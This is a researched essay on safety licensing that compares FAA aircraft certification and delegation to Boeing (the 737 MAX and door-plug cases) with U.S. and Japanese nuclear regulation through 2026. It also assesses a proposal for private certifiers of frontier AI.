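| Production certificate | The factory can reliably build that design |
| Airworthiness certificate | This particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly |

A design flaw endangers every aircraft of that type, while a manufacturing error may affect only a few. Airways notes that the airworthiness certificate applies to an individual aircraft before delivery and does not approve the design again. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need their own licences.

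A manufacturer that changes an old design can apply for an amended type certificate, which mainly covers the changes. Even so, the Boeing 737 MAX 7 went through almost a decade of review before the FAA (2026) issued its amended certificate in August 2026. Before issuing it, the FAA required Boeing to update the flight-control software and redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

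Regulators also check factories as they expand. Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line, Johnsson and Ostrower reported in November (*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

### After the aircraft enters service

Aviation has three ways to find and correct dangers that the licensing process missed.

The first is the airworthiness directive, an FAA order to inspect or repair every aircraft with a particular fault. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) describes a recent case in which Boeing lacked records of some production checks on the 787, which raised the concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank.

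The second is protected incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for a similar reason, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA then set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it, so that the regulator would not learn who had reported what. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) points out that without anonymity people might keep quiet, and analysts would lose the chance to spot dangers before they cause accidents.

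The third is an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It can't write rules or punish anyone, but it can publicly blame the FAA, which might be slow to find fault with an aircraft it has approved.

### How much credit licensing deserves

Flying has become far safer. Barnett and Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack:

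| Years | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Air passengers' risk of dying fell about 39-fold in half a century. For American airlines, the University of North Dakota puts the risk at less than 1 in 98 million. If that is the risk per flight, roughly 900 million passengers a year would mean an average of about nine deaths. Most years have none, but a single disaster can kill dozens. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

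Licensing is only one reason flying became safer. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, and flight simulators let pilots practise emergencies without danger. Radar and ground-warning devices also prevented many collisions. Engineers invented these improvements, but regulators made some compulsory, including ground-warning devices on large American airliners in the 1970s. Without that rule, an airline short of money could have put off buying the devices.

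Comparing countries gives a rough idea of the limits of a design licence. Airlines all over the world fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk was about 36 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Differences in aircraft design can't explain most of that gap. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and the supervision of airlines probably matter more, although licences cover some of those too.

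Customers' fear of crashes gives manufacturers another reason for caution. Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) uses aviation as a case study in adopting safety standards for AI. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), it examines a measured approach that begins with uses where a failure would not endanger a flight. Either nervous customers or strict regulators could explain this caution, so we can't tell from it which matters more. Fear is also slow to influence manufacturers, because passengers learn of a design fault only after a crash.

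Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how much of the improvement came from licensing. Licensing probably helped most by making good practice universal, and the directives, reports and investigations probably contributed at least as much as the initial approval.

### Delegation

Under delegation, a regulator lets the applicant's staff or a private body carry out checks on its behalf. The FAA has relied on delegation for decades because a new airliner requires thousands of compliance decisions, and the manufacturer employs most of the people qualified to make them. The FAA also struggles to staff its other work. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* reported an official finding that the FAA had too few inspectors to oversee maintenance at United Airlines.

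The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers and supervise them directly. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole unit within a manufacturer. Boeing's unit began work in 2009. Boeing selected, paid and managed the unit's members, although they were supposed to represent the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen staff.

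An engineer in that unit therefore answered to both the FAA and Boeing. If she refused to approve a part, she did her duty to the FAA but delayed her colleagues' work, and Boeing decided her pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit's members who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft, and the next month Boeing launched the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines. The MAX would reach airlines years sooner than a new design and cost far less to develop.

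The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the plane's twelfth derivative. The amended certificate let Boeing keep some features that would have broken the rules for a new design. One was the system that warns pilots of faults. Boeing estimated that updating it would cost more than $10 billion, including pilot training, and the FAA granted an exception.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which takes crews away from paying flights. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Any new feature that changed how the MAX handled could therefore be expensive.

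The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the larger engines further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

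MCAS originally worked only at high speed, when two separate measurements both indicated a steep manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version needed only the angle sensor to start it and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a single broken sensor could repeatedly force the nose down.

### What the regulator knew

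The main congressional inquiry was an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, found that Boeing employees had planned as early as 2013 to present MCAS as part of an existing system. According to the minutes of one meeting, if they called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

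Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. According to the House committee, at least four members of Boeing's delegated unit knew about this test, but none told the FAA.

In the same month that Boeing made MCAS more powerful, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. In a settlement with prosecutors in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

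In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had been made stronger, but that the agency's key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. The inspector general also found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. An international review by aviation authorities concluded that nobody at the FAA had assessed MCAS as a complete system.

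The FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. It issued the amended certificate in March 2017.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty angle sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded some of the warnings but did not mention the stabiliser problem or how the crew had dealt with it. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

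The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser, but the directive did not name MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that if nothing changed, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. Most other countries' regulators, which usually rely heavily on FAA certificates, had grounded the MAX by the time the FAA did so on 13 March. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

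### How far competition explains it

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the committee's five main factors. The others include faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment and the conflict of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA. Competition with Airbus is strongly linked to two of Boeing's decisions. Boeing updated the old 737 because it was losing orders to Airbus, and it resisted simulator training partly because not requiring it was a selling point.

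Other findings qualify the story:

- Updating the design may not have been the fatal step. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that treating the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer.
- Competition does not explain why MCAS used only one sensor. The second was already on the aircraft, and Boeing connected both after the crashes. Its engineers seem to have underestimated what a failure would do.
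- Maintenance and piloting contributed. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors, including a badly calibrated second-hand sensor and the incomplete record of the previous flight. The NTSB criticised the Ethiopian investigation for saying too little about the crew's actions. But the crews were not novices. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500.
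- Boeing was not facing a contest with a single prize. It was already behind the A320neo, and both aircraft went on to sell in the thousands.

Competition probably gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as minor, and delegation probably made it easier for that description to go unchallenged. A stricter regulator could have prevented this without ending the rivalry with Airbus. Fear of losses did not prevent it, even though the crisis proved far more expensive than the simulator discounts would have been. By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion.

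Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX complied with the rules. The House committee treated this as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed within five months. This is a serious argument against relying on a checklist, whoever does the checking.

### The reform act and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes address the failures over MCAS:

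- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer chooses for a delegated unit on large airliners, and assign advisers to them.
- Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face penalties.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical decisions.

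The act did not make the delegates fully independent, because Boeing still employs them. An expert panel that the act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a delegate when setting pay or choosing whom to lay off.

On 5 January 2024, while that panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing had removed the plug to repair rivets, put it back without four bolts, and left no record of removing it.

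This was a factory failure, and delegation of the final check did not cause it. The FAA had itself issued every MAX airworthiness certificate since 2019, including that aircraft's. Its inspectors could not see that bolts were missing behind the finished cabin wall, and nothing in the paperwork gave them a reason to look. An official check at the end of production adds little if inspectors can no longer find the evidence of a defect by then.

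The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's supervision of 737 and 787 production was not effective. The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause.

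### Delegation to Boeing in 2026

The FAA has since returned the final check to Boeing in stages:

| Date | Who issues airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787 |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA take alternate weeks for some aircraft |
| July 2026 | Boeing resumes for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA (2026) compared eight months of results from the alternate weeks and found similar production quality whether Boeing or FAA inspectors issued the certificates. That is reassuring about the final check, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both sets of inspectors missed, and FAA inspectors did miss the bolts.

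Still, there is a good argument for the decision. When the trial began, the FAA (2025) said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they might see a missing bolt before a wall covers it. The argument depends on the FAA using the inspectors that way.

Boeing is also building faster. After the door-plug failure, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. It has since raised the limit to 47, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. In October the agency certified the largest model, the MAX 10. That approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

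The following month the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. According to the German report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), the audit will also cover the FAA's new method of deciding which manufacturers pose the greatest risk.

### Private certifiers for AI

Some people want private bodies to do the checking for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) sets out the idea in detail, and bills now pending in the United States contain versions of it. Ball holds a position at Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. The plan builds on "regulatory markets", a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

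A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would write its own safety standards. A developer could apply to one for certification, followed by an audit every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's AI could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that private bodies could hire experts and update their standards faster than a government agency, and that competition would keep their costs down.

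The plan differs from aircraft delegation in several ways:

| | Aircraft | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The FAA | The private body |
| Who does the checking? | Often the manufacturer's employees | The private body |
| Who chooses the checker? | The manufacturer, subject to FAA approval | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies |
| What happens without approval? | The aircraft can't fly | The developer carries on but can be sued |

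Ball's certifiers would have a clear advantage over Boeing's delegates, because the developer would not employ them. Ball also suggests making the certifiers' staff sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many of the staff could come from the industry. But a developer could switch to a more lenient certifier, much as New York drivers could take their cars to a more lenient garage.

As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would strip every developer that body had certified of its protection from lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies, but it may not be enough in a race. Suppose a lax body would let a developer release a model three months sooner, the earlier release is worth $2 billion, and protection from lawsuits is worth $5 billion. The developer gains by choosing the lax body if the chance of revocation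 is below 40 percent.

That chance would probably be low, since revocation would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument that should be kept for serious misconduct. The FAA's treatment of Boeing suggests how reluctant officials might be. The agency took back one task after the MAX crashes but never closed Boeing's delegated unit. In May 2025, 16 months after the door plug blew off, it renewed the unit's authority for three years.

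The MAX also shows how much a regulator can miss when others do most of the checking. The FAA wrote the standards, flew test flights and kept some decisions for itself, yet its key engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Ball's commission would know less about each model, because it would mainly examine the certifiers. It would have no broad power to write rules, so it couldn't issue the equivalent of an airworthiness directive if several certifiers overlooked the same danger. The plan doesn't include protected incident reporting or a separate accident investigator, though a legislature could add both.

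Since joining would be voluntary, the plan licenses certifiers but not developers. A developer that worried little about lawsuits could stay out. One that joined would have less reason to do more than the standard required, which is the usual drawback of protection from lawsuits. Ball allows for a version in which the protection shrinks or disappears above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. That would restore some of the incentive to prevent the most serious disasters, provided the developer could pay for the damage.

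A simpler repair would be to stop developers from choosing their own certifier. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

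## The regulator's independence and the cost of its caution: nuclear power

Unlike a hired auditor, a licensing authority does not depend on applicants for work, but it still faces pressure from the government and the public. A government that wants an industry to grow may press it to approve too much, while a public that blames it only for accidents may lead it to approve too little. Critics have made both complaints about nuclear regulators, sometimes about the same agency.

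### One agency to promote and to license

Until 1954, only the government could own a nuclear reactor in the United States. That year's Atomic Energy Act let private companies build reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing it.

The AEC was also competing with other countries for prestige. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall in 1956. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build large reactors itself. The AEC preferred to have private companies build them, so it needed companies willing to do so.

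One applicant was a group of utilities that wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission withheld the panel's report from the public and issued a construction permit in August.

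Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the AEC would still have to find the reactor safe before letting it run. The AEC later approved operation, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. Congress had already responded to the secrecy in 1957 by giving the committee permanent legal status and requiring its reports on reactors to be public.

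The conflict grew as utilities ordered dozens of large reactors in the late 1960s. The reactors relied on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. When small-scale tests in Idaho went badly, the AEC held public hearings. Some of its own researchers said there that its safety rules were too weak. By then few people trusted the AEC to judge an industry it was promoting.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

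### What Three Mile Island changed

After the split, the staff's habits changed more slowly than the law. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

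President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported that October. It found that the NRC concentrated on licensing new plants, neglected the ones already running, and kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook. The NRC then stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It required better training, better control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. The utilities meanwhile founded INPO to inspect one another.

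These changes did not remove the temptation to be lenient with a plant. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that the reactor at Davis-Besse had cracks that could leak coolant. They drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

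### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had not separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials rotated through other parts of the ministry, and some senior ministry officials took jobs with utilities when they retired.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Some causes were decades old. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) points out that the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators were settled before construction began. But the operator, TEPCO, had later chances to correct them. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, far above the height the plant was prepared for, but did not build new defences.

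Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012. It called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described this as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry instead of the public. It also explained how the capture worked:

- The regulators knew less than the operators, so they depended on them for information and let them adopt many safety measures voluntarily.
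- They had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but gave TEPCO no specific instructions.
- In the 1990s, when officials considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, they asked the operators to write the justification for not doing so.

Regulatory capture does not fully explain the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The Onagawa plant, owned by another company, had the same regulator and was closer to the earthquake, but it survived, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground.

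In September 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Existing plants had to meet new standards before they could restart. In November 2024 the authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

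This caution also led to deaths. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied what happened when Japan replaced its idle reactors with imported fossil fuels after the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Most of the shutdown was a response to public fear, so the regulator was not solely responsible.

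### How a reactor gets its licence

American law offers several routes to a licence, built from these permissions:

| Permission | What the NRC decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit (optional) | The site is suitable for a reactor | Before the company chooses a design |
| Design certification (optional) | A standard design is safe for any suitable site | Before or after a buyer appears |
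| Construction permit | The preliminary design is good enough to start building | Before construction |
| Operating licence | The finished plant and its operator are safe | Near the end of construction |
| Combined licence | The company may build the plant, and may run it if it passes listed tests | Before construction |

The older route has two steps, a construction permit followed by an operating licence. It lets a company begin building before its design is final, but the company may spend billions without knowing whether it can run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, for example, cost more than $5 billion and never sold power commercially. New York's state and county governments refused to take part in evacuation plans, and the dispute continued for years after the plant was built. By the time the NRC licensed it in 1989, the owner had already agreed to close it.

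That same year the NRC created the combined licence, which settles most arguments before construction. But the company has to finish much more of its design first. It may also need the NRC's permission to depart from that design, so a builder's mistake can become a licensing problem. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, workers laid steel reinforcement that did not match the licensed design, and construction was delayed for months while the NRC amended the licence.

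Once a plant is running, at least two resident inspectors usually work there every day. Specialists visit to check matters such as fire protection and security. The NRC grades each problem by how much it raises the risk of an accident, and inspects a plant more often if its grades are poor. It can fine the owner or order a shutdown.

### The charge of excessive caution

Like a drug regulator, the NRC has an incentive to be too cautious. If a coal plant kept running because nobody built a reactor to replace it, few people would blame the NRC for the deaths the plant caused.

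Delaying a reactor can lead to many deaths if coal or gas is burned instead. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that in Europe coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates a year's delay would lead to about 200 deaths if coal replaced it, or about 24 if gas did. A modern coal plant with good filters would kill far fewer people, and a delay causes no deaths if the company would not have built the reactor anyway.

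Proving that a reactor is safe is also expensive. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its application for design certification. The NRC accepted the application for review in 2017 and completed the certification in 2023.

But economics, not licensing, stopped most of the recent American projects. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors, and companies finished two of them, both at Vogtle. Cheap natural gas, weak growth in demand and the cost of construction stopped the others.

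### What made reactors expensive

People have long disputed whether the regulator is to blame for that cost. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. Costs rose steeply for American reactors begun from the late 1960s, rose much more slowly in France, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nothing in the technology itself makes reactors more expensive over time.

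Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the study hid the real expense. They objected to including early experimental and demonstration reactors, whose high costs make later ones look like an improvement, and to leaving out interest, which adds a great deal to the cost of slow projects. A plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly and borrowed at 8 percent, costs about $6.1 billion in total if construction takes five years and $7.7 billion if it takes ten.

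Overnight cost excludes interest, so critics are right that it understates what customers paid, but it is still useful for judging whether construction itself became harder. Critics have also questioned the South Korean figures, which came from the state-owned utility. South Korea's low costs also do not prove that it regulated well. In 2012 and 2013 it discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and it had to shut several reactors.

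In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) divided the cost of American plants into dozens of accounts, such as the reactor vessel, concrete and supervision, and calculated how much each had contributed to the increase. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had estimated.

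However, regulation also contributes to soft costs. A safety rule that requires more paperwork, or makes welders wait for an inspector, appears in the accounts as extra supervision and lower productivity. The study is good evidence that hardware is a small part of the problem, but it can't cleanly separate the effects of strict rules from those of a badly run site.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) help explain why. They compared French and American reactors with separate equations for cost and construction time, because delays and high costs can cause each other. Building similar reactors lowered costs, but only when the same firm managed the projects. Construction was also faster when fewer designs were being built at once, which lowered costs indirectly. France had one utility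 and a few standard designs. In the United States, many utilities hired different firms and altered the designs, so lessons from one site often did not reach the next.

Together the studies suggest that a regulator can affect some of these costs much more than others:

| Source of cost | Evidence | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Review fees and waiting before construction | Small beside the cost of a large plant, heavy for a small one | Faster reviews |
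| Strict rules known in advance | More material and more checking | Dropping rules that add little safety |
| Rules that change during construction | About 50 American reactors were being built when Three Mile Island melted down | Stable rules |
| Unfinished designs and poor management | Supervision and low productivity drove much of the rise | Finishing the design first |
| Lost skills | Vogtle followed a gap of decades | Building the same design repeatedly |

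The new reactors at Vogtle had their licences by February 2012. Their cost then rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, and they were finished about seven years late. Projects in France and Finland, under other regulators, ran more than a decade late. Regulatory fees of $100 million would have been about 0.3 percent of Vogtle's final cost. The same fees would be 10 percent of the cost of a $1 billion reactor, which is why the makers of small reactors complain most.

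The timing of a regulator's demands matters more than the length of its review. If the NRC asks for another year, the added interest at 8 percent is $16 million for a company that has spent $200 million and $800 million for one that has spent $10 billion. So a thorough review before construction may be cheap if it prevents changes later.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump took the side of those who think the NRC asks too much. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks without counting what its caution costs, and sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Its main instructions are:

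- to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within a year
- to enforce these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge an applicant
- to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety
- to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and reconsider its approach to radiation
- to set a high bar for demanding design changes once construction has started

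The last instruction fits the cost studies best, because late changes are expensive. But it could do harm if a plant under construction had the same fault as one that had just melted down.

According to the order, hourly fees reward the NRC for slow reviews. That is only partly fair, since the law makes the agency recover most of its budget from the industry anyway. Longer reviews mainly shift the bill from existing licence holders to applicants. A cap on fees creates the opposite incentive. If the cap covers 20,000 hours of work at $300 an hour but an unusual design needs 30,000, the NRC must find $3 million elsewhere, refuse the application or stop asking questions.

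The reform began before the order. Breakthrough Journal's *Can Trump Expedite a Nuclear Renaissance?* notes that many of the order's directives match the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024. That law directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The agency's mission statement now includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy, a change that members of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) praised at a hearing in May.

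### Permits and rules by late 2026

The NRC has approved three advanced reactor projects for construction this year:

| Project | Approved | Design | NRC review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Kemmerer, Wyoming | March 2026 | One reactor cooled by liquid sodium | Under 18 months |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River, Tennessee | September 2026 | The first small modular reactor to get an American construction permit | 14 months |
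| Long Mott, a Dow chemical site in Texas | November 2026 | Four small reactors cooled by gas | 18-month schedule |

These reviews are clearly faster than before. Nuclear Engineering International puts the 18-month schedule at about half the traditional time. But the order can't be the only reason, because TerraPower applied in March 2024, more than a year before Trump signed it (NRC, 2026).

All three projects are using the older two-step route, and TerraPower and Long Mott still need operating licences. *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the complaint that this is "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date". The unions made much the same complaint about Fermi 1. By the time the NRC considers an operating licence, the company will have spent a great deal, and refusing will be harder.

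A permit also does not guarantee that a plant will be built. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Dow said receiving its permit was not a final decision to go ahead. Young (2026) notes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs are still high and no small modular reactor yet runs commercially in the United States.

Rewriting the rules has gone more slowly. POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reports that the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules by May 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would miss the 18-month deadline, which passed on 23 November. In March the agency finished Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes another proposal, which is 553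 pages long.

Three recent rules show how the process is changing:

- Hearings on objections to a licence will start before the staff finish their technical review, and most should end within about a year. The safety standards stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).
- Applicants can use test results from reactors that the Energy or War departments have authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must still prove compliance and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.
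- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which objected to Fermi 1, will concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. Its chairman supports the change, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (2026) reports.

In July 2025, Camacho and Behr reported in *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* that a member of Trump's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to approve tested reactor designs automatically. The final rule on test results is milder than many people feared, because it leaves the burden of proof on the applicant. But it will protect the public only if the NRC's staff feel free to reject weak evidence.

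### How much radiation is too much

The most disputed change concerns radiation. The NRC has long assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. It therefore makes plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when those doses are already below the legal limit.

The executive order overstates the case when it says that the linear no-threshold model lacks a sound scientific basis. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that the rate of death from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per gray, a unit of absorbed radiation. At that rate, a worker who absorbed 20 milligrays over a career would be about 1 percent more likely to die of a solid cancer than without that exposure. Effects at still lower doses are too small to measure reliably, so the data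 can't prove that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero, but they offer little support for a safe threshold.

The order's argument about cost is better. Even if every dose does some harm, a plant can spend millions to prevent a tiny fraction of one death, and that money might save more lives elsewhere. This is a reason to ask what each precaution achieves, which the word "reasonably" already allows.

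In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing its ALARA requirements with fixed dose thresholds. According to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the proposal would also let plants average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, request higher limits for the public. The committee supports efficient regulation but questions whether anyone has assessed the combined effect of so many changes. That worry is reasonable, because changes that each look harmless can together remove several layers of a plant's protection.

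### Power for the AI race

The executive order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that need more nuclear power. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) likewise presents the Clinch River approval in the context of a race by utilities and technology companies to find electricity. Amazon has invested in X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

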